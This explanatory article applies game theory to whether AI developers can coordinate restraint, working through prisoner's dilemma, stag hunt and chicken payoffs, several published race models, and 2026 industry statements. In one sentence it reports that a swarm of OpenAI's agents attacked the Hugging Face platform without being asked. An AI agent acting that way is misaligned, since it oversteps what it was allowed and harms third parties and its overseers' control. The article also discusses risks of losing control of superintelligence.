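# Impossibility results for coordinated restraint in AI development

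## What would count as proof that restraint cannot be coordinated

Coordinated restraint in AI development means that the firms and states building the most capable AI systems agree to advance more slowly than they could, and then keep to the agreement. They can pause, which means stopping development, or pace, which means advancing in step with progress in safety. The opposite of restraint is racing, which means advancing as fast as possible. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide, can be used to study whether self-interested parties can keep such an agreement. Some of its findings are impossibility results, which are proofs that no agreement will deliver a stated outcome under stated assumptions. Several proofs show that AI developers cannot coordinate under particular conditions, which may or may not describe the developers, but no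 proof shows that coordination is impossible under all conditions.

### How developers put the question in 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement that employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July, discusses what could follow once AI systems automate AI research. More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI were among them. The signatories said that each company, and each country, is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on its own, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow everyone at once. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added in a personal comment that going slower would buy much-needed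 time, but "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had signed too, and in September he set out a plan of his own. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI systems were starting to help build their own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and over the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to do. His plan has three steps:

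- each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, which Anthropic committed to without waiting for the others;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law stands in the way;
- democratic governments try to reach terms with authoritarian ones.

According to *The problem with slowing down AI*, a report in The Times of Israel, Amodei also ranked possible international terms by difficulty. A ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons, is the most feasible. Testing models before release is harder, a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement is harder still, and a full pacing or pause is the hardest. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". The reasons given there concern desirability: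 authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that AI can be built safely. Showing that a pause is infeasible would take a different argument, about what the parties would do.

Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told the same reporters that the cooperation a slowdown requires is "highly unrealistic" in today's world. That forecast may well be right, but a proof would have to specify the parties and what each can do, wants and knows, and then show that restraint fails in every stable pattern of behaviour open to them.

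### The parts of a game

A game has players, strategies and payoffs. The players here are developers. A strategy is a plan for what a player does in every situation that could arise. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome, all things considered. If a developer fears losing control of its own systems, its payoffs reflect that fear as well as its profits.

The smallest useful case has two developers, A and B, who each choose once and at the same time. In each cell, A's payoff is on the left and B's is on the right.

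| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | s, t |
| **A races** | t, s | 1, 1 |

A developer's payoff is t if it races while the other restrains, and s if it restrains while the other races. Neither has a fixed value here, because nearly all of the analysis depends on what they are.

Suppose that t is 4 and s is 0. If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. Racing is a dominant strategy for A, meaning that it is best whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had restrained. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Moving from mutual racing to mutual restraint would be a Pareto improvement, a change that benefits at least one player and harms none. The developers in this example can know this and still fail to sustain mutual restraint, because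 either gains by racing while the other restrains.

A Pareto improvement depends only on outcomes for the players, so a price cartel is one for its members. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, objected to Amodei's plan on similar grounds, arguing that a small group of companies with aligned commercial interests should not write the rules for everybody else. A theorem about the players' payoffs can show whether developers can coordinate, but not whether the rest of the world should want them to.

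The central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. When t is 4 and s is 0, mutual racing is the only equilibrium. Other games have several, and the definition gives no reason to expect one over another.

### Impossible, possible, guaranteed

Three claims about restraint are easy to confuse. Restraint is impossible in a game if it occurs in no equilibrium. It is possible if it occurs in at least one, even if racing is also an equilibrium. It is guaranteed only if it occurs in every equilibrium.

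The table can produce all of these. With t at 4 and s at 0, restraint is impossible. If t falls to 2 and s stays at 0, A does best by matching B. When B restrains, A gets 3 from restraining and 2 from racing. When B races, A gets 1 from racing and 0 from restraining. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each developer chooses at random, restraining with probability one half. If B restrains with probability p, A expects 3p from restraining and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from racing. These are equal when p is one half, so A will restrain if it thinks B is more likely than not to restrain. Restraint is possible, but two developers who distrust each other can keep racing indefinitely without either making a mistake.

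If s is also raised to 2, restraining is better than racing whatever the other player does. It yields 3 rather than 2 if the other restrains, and 2 rather than 1 if the other races, so restraint is dominant and therefore guaranteed.

Setting t to 4 and s to 2 shows why a theorem must also state whose restraint it is about. A developer does best by racing alone, but its rival would rather restrain than race too. Mutual restraint is therefore not an equilibrium, but there are two equilibria in which one developer restrains and the other races.

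*Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, describes a model of two rivals in which researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, found much the same four cases. Both rivals pause in "Safe Harmony", and both race in "Preemption". In "Trust", both would prefer to pause but each fears betrayal. In "Subversion", the leader pauses while the laggard sprints. The researchers derive the cases from the capability gap, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control and uncertainty about whether the prize exists.

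Proving that coordinated restraint is impossible requires showing that no equilibrium includes it, so a single equilibrium with restraint refutes the claim. An equilibrium with racing shows only that restraint is not guaranteed. Companies are racing now, but this is weak evidence of impossibility, because they would race with t at 4 and might also race with t at 2.

The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* claimed that a developer would lose out by slowing down alone while the others race, which implies that s is below 1. They made no claim about t, and without t nobody can tell whether restraint is impossible or merely unsecured. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) nevertheless called the situation the "classic prisoner's dilemma" because everyone may be safer slowing down together while whoever slows alone risks defeat, a description that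 fits both games.

Connor Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, also spoke of "a kind of prisoner's dilemma" in the Council's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. He thinks neither company wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. But assurance does not help in a true prisoner's dilemma, because a developer who knew that its rival had slowed would still race, and collect 4 instead of 3. If the companies lack only assurance, they are in the game where t is 2, and they can achieve mutual restraint.

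Which game it is depends on what a developer would gain by breaking away. Amodei argued, in a passage that The Times of Israel quotes, that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up "relatively little strategic advantage", which would make t low. Martin's account of the stock market suggests that t is high. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the week when their chief executives called for a slowdown. Neither argument is a measurement of t.

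### Moves in sequence and payoffs over time

The order of moves can change which claim is true. Suppose t is still 2 and s is still 0, but A chooses first and B sees the choice. If B plans to race whatever happens, A does best to race too, and B's plan is a best reply to that, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. But B's threat to race even if A restrains is empty, because B would then get 3 by restraining and only 2 by racing. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the players would still carry out their threats and promises at every point of the game. The only outcome that meets this stricter test is for A to restrain and B to follow, so restraint is now guaranteed, whereas it was only possible when both moved at once.

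When t is 4, the same opening move fails. If A restrains, B sees this and races, leaving A with 0, so A never restrains first. Going first therefore helps only if the follower doesn't want to exploit it. Anthropic's unilateral commitment to outside evaluators resembles such a move, although letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than slowing down.

Developers also interact more than once, and a payoff next year usually counts for less than the same payoff today. Discounting represents this by multiplying a payoff by a factor δ, between 0 and 1, for each period of delay. A payoff of 3 now and in every later period is worth 3/(1 − δ) today, which is 30 when δ is 0.9 and 6 when δ is 0.5. A developer that is impatient, or expects the contest to end soon, has a low δ and gives little weight to later losses from a broken agreement.

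### What an impossibility theorem leaves open

An impossibility theorem proves that an outcome cannot occur if a given set of assumptions all hold. Anyone who still wants the outcome can look for an assumption to make false, since the theorem no longer applies if even one of them fails.

The prisoner's dilemma is a small example. Its conclusion assumes that t is above 3 and s is below 1, that the players meet only once, and that nobody can punish a racer. Suppose an outside authority can detect racing and impose a fine f. With t at 4 and s at 0, racing against a restrained rival now yields 4 − f, compared with 3 for restraint. Against a racing rival, it yields 1 − f, compared with 0 for restraint. Any fine above 1 therefore makes restraint dominant. Changing this one assumption turns the impossibility into a guarantee of restraint, although the original proof remains valid.

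AI researchers have collected impossibility results for some time, though mainly about machines and hardly at all about the people who build them. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, listed more than forty and sorted them by the mechanism that produces the contradiction:

- deduction, where a formal system cannot prove every truth or decide every question (Gödel's and Turing's theorems);
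- induction, where limited experience fits too many explanations;
- indistinguishability, where observation loses information, so that different inner states look alike from outside;
- tradeoffs, where several desirable properties cannot all hold together, as in Arrow's theorem on voting;
- intractability, where a solution exists but time, memory or computing power runs out.

The classification also separates results about formal models from results about systems that learn from data. None of its entries concerns an agreement between developers. The closest is an original proof sketch about a self-interested software agent that someone copies by mistake. Neither copy can perfectly control the other, because each wants the same scarce resource for itself. Most results on restraint would be classified as tradeoffs, since they involve a conflict among self-interest, the lack of an enforcer and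 a good outcome. Results on secret development would be classified under indistinguishability.

Brcic and Yampolskiy also found that some theorems are too specific, or rest on implicit assumptions that limit their use. For example, the "no free lunch" theorems establish that all learning algorithms perform equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely. Problems in practice have some structure, so some algorithms do better than others. Another proof, that humanity cannot keep control of a superior intelligence, uses self-referential paradoxes to rule out perfect control by explicit command. Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that it would apply just as well to control over human beings, and even to self-control. People manage both imperfectly, and often well enough. Similarly, a proof that no treaty inspection regime can catch every hidden project would leave open whether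 one could catch most of them.

### The assumptions that carry the results

Results about restraint depend mainly on eight assumptions. Payoffs come first, for the reasons shown in the table. The second assumption is about knowledge. Many theorems require the players to know the game they are in, and some require common knowledge, where everyone knows a fact, knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it helps to establish common knowledge that coordination mechanisms may be needed.

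Repetition matters because a developer that will meet its rivals again has something to lose by cheating, while one on the verge of a decisive lead may not. Monitoring determines whether anyone would notice the cheating. Amodei compared his speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles. The columnist in The New Indian Express replied that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training its own successor looks from outside like one answering ordinary questions. Amodei's answer is to embed evaluators in the companies that allow it.

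The table included only two parties. In practice there are several American companies, their Chinese rivals and smaller firms outside any agreement, and each may hope that the others will bear the burden of restraint. Private information is another obstacle, because a developer knows better than anyone else how much it would lose by slowing down and can overstate that loss when it bargains.

Enforcement means an outside authority that can hold the parties to their word. Companies within one country have such an authority above them, but states do not. Amodei prefers regulation because it also covers those "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", a passage that The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes and attacks. However, existing US law may work against an agreement between companies. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a pact between competitors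 to slow down raises serious issues under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, because it can look like an agreement to restrict output.

The last assumption in standard results is that each player is a single mind that maximises its own payoff and cannot bind itself in advance. AI companies fit this description only loosely, since more than a thousand people in the industry, including senior executives, have signed a public request for help in slowing it down.

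## When racing pays whatever the others do

When t was 4 and s was 0, both developers raced although both preferred mutual restraint. This result follows in a few lines from the order of the four payoffs, whatever their exact values. Anyone who calls AI development a prisoner's dilemma is claiming that the developers' payoffs come in that order. Most of the dispute over applying the result to AI is about whether a developer would do better by racing when its rival holds back.

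### The proof

The customary letters for the payoffs are T for racing alone (the temptation), R for mutual restraint, P for mutual racing and S for restraining alone. A prisoner's dilemma is any game of this kind in which

T > R > P > S.

Racing is then dominant. Against a restrained rival it yields T instead of R, and against a racing rival it yields P instead of S. A developer that thinks its rival will restrain with probability p gains

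p(T − R) + (1 − p)(P − S)

by racing. Both differences are positive, so the gain is positive for every p from 0 to 1. No equilibrium can therefore contain any restraint, even one in which developers choose at random, because a developer that restrained one time in a hundred would do better to race that time too. Mutual racing is an equilibrium, since whoever restrained alone would drop from P to S, and it is the only one. Yet both developers prefer mutual restraint, because R is greater than P.

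Racing is the dominant strategy whenever T > R and P > S. The first inequality represents the temptation to exploit a rival's restraint, and the second represents the fear of having one's own restraint exploited. The remaining inequality, R > P, means that mutual racing leaves everyone worse off than mutual restraint, but it isn't needed for racing to be dominant.

### Promises that cost nothing to break

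Suppose the developers can talk for as long as they like before choosing, and each promises to restrain. Talking does not change the payoffs, so racing is still best for each developer whether or not it believes its rival's promise. The promises also do not reveal what the developers intend, because a developer that plans to race also wants its rival to restrain, and so will make the same promise as an honest one.

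A promise matters only if breaking it carries a penalty, like the fine in the earlier example. Mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium once the penalty is at least T − R, and restraint becomes dominant once the penalty exceeds both T − R and P − S.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits, but sets no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop AI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines the accord in a model where each AI company chooses how much of its computing power to use for making systems more capable. In the model, the accord does not slow the race because it neither restricts that choice nor reduces the gain from speeding up.

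The audits could still reduce the danger by making companies work harder on safety. In Gan's main scenario, racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Requiring every company to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety lowers this to 53.6%, while a common limit on capability research lowers it to 4.1%. The inputs are illustrative, so the gap between the two policies is more informative than either figure.

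### Other orders of the payoffs

The other cases in the earlier example are also well-known games. The example is a stag hunt when t is 2 and s is 0, chicken when t is 4 and s is 2, and harmony when t and s are both 2. The table adds deadlock and leaves out equilibria in which the developers choose at random.

| Game | Order of payoffs | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | both race |
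| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | both race |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | both restrain, or both race |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | one races, the other restrains |
| Harmony | R > T and S > P | both restrain |

In a deadlock, the developers would rather all race than all restrain, so they have no use for an agreement, even if everyone else wants them to make one. The stag hunt is named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a hare alone. In this game, a developer isn't tempted to race if its rival restrains, but it may race for fear that the rival will. Talk can help because a developer that believes its rival's promise to restrain also wants to keep its own.

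Chicken is the reverse case, with temptation but no fear. Two drivers head towards each other, and each hopes the other will swerve, but swerving alone is better than crashing. AI development would resemble chicken if it were so dangerous for both developers to race that each would rather give way than race a rival it couldn't stop. A game with neither temptation nor fear is called harmony.

### A first-mover prize against a shared cost

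The best-known formal model of the question comes from RAND, an American policy research organisation. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, consider two countries that want artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thought in most or all economic and military tasks. Each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. The model has four quantities:

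- A is the payoff to the country that develops AGI first;
- B is the payoff to the other country, which can still adopt the technology;
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace comes first when its rival accelerates, which is below one half;
- c is a cost that both countries bear if either accelerates, and covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

Two countries that choose the same pace have equal chances of coming first. The expected payoffs are therefore:

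- R = 0.5A + 0.5B
- T = (1 − x)A + xB − c
- P = 0.5A + 0.5B − c
- S = xA + (1 − x)B − c

Subtracting R from T gives (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c, so a country gains by accelerating against a restrained rival if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

This is the report's condition for a prisoner's dilemma. Its left side is the extra chance of coming first multiplied by how much more first place is worth than second.

Suppose that A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25. Winning is then worth 8 more than losing, and accelerating raises the chance of winning by 0.25, so accelerating is worth 2. If c is 1, the payoffs T, R, P and S are 7, 6, 5 and 3, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 3, they are 5, 6, 3 and 1. T is now lower than R, so the countries are in a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

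The cost c affects temptation but not fear. Once the rival has accelerated, a country bears c whatever it does, so P − S is (0.5 − x)(A − B). This is positive as long as first place is worth more than second and speed helps to win it. Mutual acceleration therefore remains an equilibrium however terrible the catastrophe, so in this model a large enough danger makes restraint possible but cannot guarantee it.

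That conclusion depends on c being the same whether one country accelerates or both do, an assumption Abraham and colleagues list among the model's limitations. Suppose instead that both countries accelerating adds a further cost of 3. With c at 1, P falls from 5 to 2, below S, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a game of chicken. With c at 3, P falls from 3 to 0 while S stays at 1, and the stag hunt becomes a harmony game.

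The model also assumes that the countries are identical and equally well informed. It does not estimate any of the four quantities, so it does not show which game the United States and China are playing. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the two are in a prisoner's dilemma if both think the benefits of being first outweigh the risks. If both came to think the risks were greater, their incentives would favour cooperation, though each would still need a way to verify what the other was doing.

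### When a front-runner would rather pause

Real rivals are rarely level. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not gone through peer review, give one state a lead. This is the KU Leuven model with the four cases of Safe Harmony, Preemption, Trust and Subversion. A front-runner and a laggard both seek artificial superintelligence, an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. Four variables describe their situation:

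- Δ is the front-runner's lead in computing power, research and wealth, with 0 for parity;
- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, where a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W;
- C is the cost of losing control of a superintelligence, which falls on both states and can exceed 1;
- σ is the uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built, and a high σ makes a lead count for less.

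If a racing state wins, it loses control of its system with probability k. Roussel and colleagues set k at 15%, citing surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses has no such risk but can still win. "Pausing" in this model therefore means slow and perfectly safe development, which is closer to pacing than to stopping.

Let f = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)) be the front-runner's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and let g be its chance when it alone races. Racing against a paused rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^b, where b = k/σ.

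If the laggard pauses, the front-runner's payoff from pausing too is

f + (1 − f)(1 − W) = (1 − W) + fW.

Its payoff from racing is

g[(1 − k) − kC] + (1 − g)(1 − W) = (1 − W) + g[W − k(1 + C)].

Pausing is at least as good when fW ≥ g[W − k(1 + C)], which rearranges to k(1 + C) ≥ W(1 − f/g). The rule for the odds makes 1 − f/g equal to (1 − f)(1 − e^(−b)). The front-runner therefore prefers a moratorium, provided the laggard also observes it, when

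C ≥ (W/k)(1 − f)(1 − e^(−b)) − 1.

The laggard's condition is the same with f in place of 1 − f:

C ≥ (W/k)f(1 − e^(−b)) − 1.

Since f is above one half, the laggard has to fear catastrophe more than the leader does before it will pause. The laggard gains more from speed because it would probably lose without it.

When the rival is racing, the front-runner pauses if C is at least (1 − k)(W/k)(1 − f)(e^b − 1) − 1. The laggard's threshold again has f in place of 1 − f.

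Take a winner-takes-all contest, with W at 1, and set Δ and σ both at 0.1. The front-runner wins 73% of the time if both pause. By racing alone it would raise its chance to 92%, while the laggard could go from 27% to 62%. If the rival pauses, the front-runner's threshold is 0.39 and the laggard's is 2.79. If the rival races, they are 4.31 and 13.42. The outcome depends on C as follows:

- below 0.39, racing is dominant for both states, and this is a prisoner's dilemma;
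- between 0.39 and 2.79, the front-runner would join a moratorium, but the laggard races whatever happens, so both race;
- between 2.79 and 4.31, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both equilibria;
- above 4.31, the front-runner pauses whatever happens and the laggard does best to follow.

With C at 3, for example, the payoffs are these, with the front-runner's on the left in each cell:

| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
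|---|---|---|
| **Front-runner pauses** | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.10, 0.25 |
| **Front-runner races** | 0.37, −0.34 | 0.17, −0.22 |

A moratorium is a fragile equilibrium here because the laggard gains only 0.02 by keeping to it. A small error in the estimate of C could reverse its choice.

In the range from 0.39 to 2.79, the game is not a prisoner's dilemma, because the front-runner is not tempted to race. Restraint is still impossible, because one tempted party is enough to prevent it. Polborn (2025) found something similar in a model of dangerous competition, where the most reckless player alone determines whether a given level of activity is an equilibrium. Persuading the more cautious government that superintelligence is dangerous may therefore achieve nothing by itself.

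If the lead, Δ, rises to 0.2, the front-runner pauses and the laggard races for every C between 1.35 and 3.56, the case Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. At exact parity, each state will join a moratorium once C reaches 1.59. That threshold falls to 0.76 if σ rises to 0.2, or to 0.81 if W falls to 0.7 instead. Doubt about whether the prize exists, or a smaller prize, makes restraint considerably easier.

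Roussel and colleagues argue that perceived C is rising. They cite a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause and drew more than 30,000 signatures, polls showing public alarm, and the declaration on AI risk that 28 countries endorsed at Bletchley Park that November. This is good evidence that more people fear catastrophe, but C also depends on how bad they think defeat would be. When W is 1, C is how much worse catastrophe is than defeat, divided by how much better victory is than defeat. A government that regards defeat as almost as bad as extinction therefore has a C near zero, however seriously it takes the danger.

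### Firms that race towards a loss

Both of these models give each side only two choices. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), competing firms instead divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety delays AGI but lowers the chance of "doom", an existential catastrophe. Splitting the same total resources among more firms leads the industry to put a larger share into speed and makes doom more likely if AGI arrives.

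In the model, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but firms still race. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the market, so it may as well try to win while others are racing.

In an example with invented numbers, two firms have equal chances of building AGI first. A safe AGI is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the loser, doom is worth −20 to each firm, and the probability of doom is 40% whoever wins. The winner expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, which is −2, and the loser expects −8. If its rival races, a firm expects −5 from racing, the average of the two, and −8 from withdrawing, so it races. If both withdrew, each would get 0, and a firm that instead built AGI alone would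 expect −2. With T = −2, R = 0, P = −5 and S = −8, the game is a stag hunt, so the firms may be willing to stop together even though each would race if the other did.

UChicago Harris reports that in the model, if one company credibly commits to more caution, its competitors should slow down too, and all may end up better off. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same commitment would not change what competitors do. But Gan finds that when one company adopts the pace that would be best for all, its rivals slow only part of the way, and risk falls much less than under a rule that binds everyone. Whether rivals slow down at all also depends on how the prize is structured.

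Bueno de Mesquita concluded from the model that a firm asking for industry-wide rules may be acting in its own interest, since rules that bind everyone relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. That would explain why some executives invest billions of dollars in AI while calling for regulation. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical market size. According to UChicago Harris, more resources may improve safety where there are few competitors.

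### How the probability of doom changes the game

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher on the online forum LessWrong, makes the case against dominance with fewer moving parts. Two sides decide whether to build superintelligence at all. If neither builds, nothing happens and both get 0. If one wins the race and keeps control of its system, it gains v and the other side loses v. With probability q the winner loses control, and both sides suffer doom, a loss of d. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. The payoffs are:

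- R = 0
- T = (1 − q)v − qd
- P = −qd
- S = −(1 − q)v − qd

The prize disappears from P because, at even odds, the chance of gaining v offsets the chance of losing it. Fear is always present, since P is above S for every q below 1. Temptation is present only when T is above 0, which means that

q < v/(v + d).

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below this value and a stag hunt above it. The crossover is at 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The table uses the 10% case, with v set at 1 and d at 9.

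| q | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 0 | −0.45 | −1.4 | prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | −1 | 0 | −1.8 | −2.6 | stag hunt |

The harm from losing doesn't affect the crossover, because neither T nor R includes the possibility of losing. A developer that fears losing more has more reason to distrust its rival, but no more reason to betray it. The harm does matter when q is very low. If the loser loses only half as much as the winner gains, and d is still nine times v, the game is a deadlock when q is below about 2.7%, meaning that both sides prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint.

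The post assumes that the first superintelligence to arrive determines the future. If it is aligned, pursuing the goals its makers intended, no later system can cause doom. A second developer joining the race therefore adds no danger, so fear persists however high q is. In the discussion below the post, the author accepts that this changes if a loser's misaligned system can also cause doom. Harmony then becomes possible over the whole upper range of q.

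The boundary can be worked out under simple assumptions. Let the two systems fail independently, each with probability q, and let a loser's misaligned system cause doom with probability λ. A developer that joins a rival's race adds λq(1 − q) to the chance of doom. Its expected loss from doom grows by λq(1 − q)d, and in return it avoids a certain defeat, which would cost it (1 − q)v. Joining is a mistake if the added loss is the larger of the two, or

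q > v/(λd).

With d at nine times v, the boundary is 11% if a misaligned loser always causes doom and 22% if it does so half the time. Above the boundary, restraint is dominant, so the developers need not trust each other. Much of the strategic answer depends on whether a second, slower project adds to the danger, which is partly a technical question about how well an aligned superintelligence could contain a misaligned one.

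### The case that racing still dominates

The dilemma returns if the prize is large enough. The post quotes the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that governments which understood AI well enough to fear it would also see that falling months behind could mean falling behind for good. On this argument, educating governments about AI would raise v as well as q and d. If v came to equal d, the crossover, v/(v + d), would be 50%, and restraint would not be an equilibrium until the probability of doom passed that level. Hunter Ash, another writer the post quotes, says that deterrence fails unless the probability is "well north of 50%", which is correct only for someone who values victory at least as highly as they fear doom.

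Some decision-makers may do that. A reader replied to the post that winning could mean shaping the whole future by one's own values. For a leader who hopes that superintelligence will defeat ageing, it could also mean living more or less indefinitely instead of dying. The payoffs in the theorem are the decision-makers' own, and they might not weigh a catastrophe as the rest of humanity would.

Low perceived risk has the same effect as a large prize. According to the post, Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero". If d is nine times v, a leader who puts the risk at 10% is on the boundary between racing and restraint, and one who puts it at 5% will race against a restrained rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate even a double-digit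 risk of losing control if the alternative were to lag behind a rival. But that reasoning assumes the rival is already racing, so the motive is fear, which fits a stag hunt as well as a prisoner's dilemma.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of the potential catastrophe does not deter anyone from deploying AGI. In his model, two players choose when to deploy, and a catastrophe costs both the same whoever causes it. The cost therefore cancels out when a player compares deploying with waiting. A larger potential catastrophe lowers the expected value of deployment for everyone but makes neither player more willing to wait. This widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", the conditions in which rational players deploy at a negative expected value.

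The cost does cancel when the rival is going ahead anyway, which is why c drops out of P − S in the RAND model. But when the rival would stop too, a developer that also stops avoids the catastrophe, so the cost no longer cancels and T can fall below R. Tan acknowledges this difference, describing the RAND model as one of conditions before a race begins and his own as one in which the opponent accelerates by default. His result is strong evidence against slowing down alone in a race that will continue. It does not rule out an agreement to stop together, unless the race has gone so far that neither side can stop.

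Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the pro-racing view as a prisoner's dilemma and then reject its payoffs. They argue that racing increases several risks, that its benefits may be overestimated, and that it makes opponents more likely to race. The effect on opponents doesn't matter if racing is their dominant strategy, because they would race anyway, but it could be decisive in a stag hunt.

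Katzke and Futerman (2025) accept that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, but argue that this counts against racing because such a large advantage would also raise the risks of war between great powers, losing control and undermining liberal democracy. They conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. Grace (2026) likewise argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish player. How long a lead would last is also unsettled. According to another RAND report, it depends on economic feedback, which may turn an early lead into a lasting advantage or let it fade.

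No one has measured these payoffs, and the models define restraint differently. In the RAND model a restrained country still builds AGI at a normal pace, in the KU Leuven model it builds superintelligence slowly and without risk, and in the LessWrong post it builds nothing. The theorem is not in dispute. If T is above R and P is above S for both developers, they will race, and no unenforced promise will stop them. But two people who accept the proof and agree that the chance of doom is 10% can still disagree about whether an agreement to stop could hold, if one thinks doom is as bad as victory is good and the other thinks it is 99 times worse.

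## What developers know about one another

A developer that would stop if its rivals did has to judge whether they will, and one that intends to race has to judge how close they are. Knowing more about rivals' progress can make a race more dangerous, while uncertainty about their intentions can prevent a pause that every developer wants. Two well-known theorems show that exchanging messages does not always help.

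### When rivals can see each other's progress

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of an AI race in which safety slows a developer down. Each developer has a capability drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ, then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the developer with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

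A developer gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's succeeds, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. The enmity e is 0 if a developer doesn't care who wins, and 1 if it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, developers differ widely in capability, so cutting safety seldom changes who wins.

Suppose that nobody knows any capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real state of AI research in 2013, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Each of n developers then chooses the same s and wins with probability 1/n. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning, instead of watching an equally safe rival win, is worth se, so the gain is εse/µ. The cost is ε/n, which is the extra chance of disaster multiplied by the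 chance that the developer would have won anyway. Gain and cost balance when

s = µ/(en),

or at complete safety if this exceeds 1.

If each developer knows its own capability x but nobody else's, similar reasoning gives s = x/(en − e + 1), again with a maximum of 1. Stronger developers are therefore more careful than weaker ones. The strongest developer still wins, so the winner is reckless only if all of them are weak.

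If every capability is public, the outcome depends on the gap Δ between the leader and the runner-up. When the leader's safety is s, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). These are equal when s = Δ/e, which is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. Two developers who know they are equally capable therefore take no precautions.

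For two developers, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

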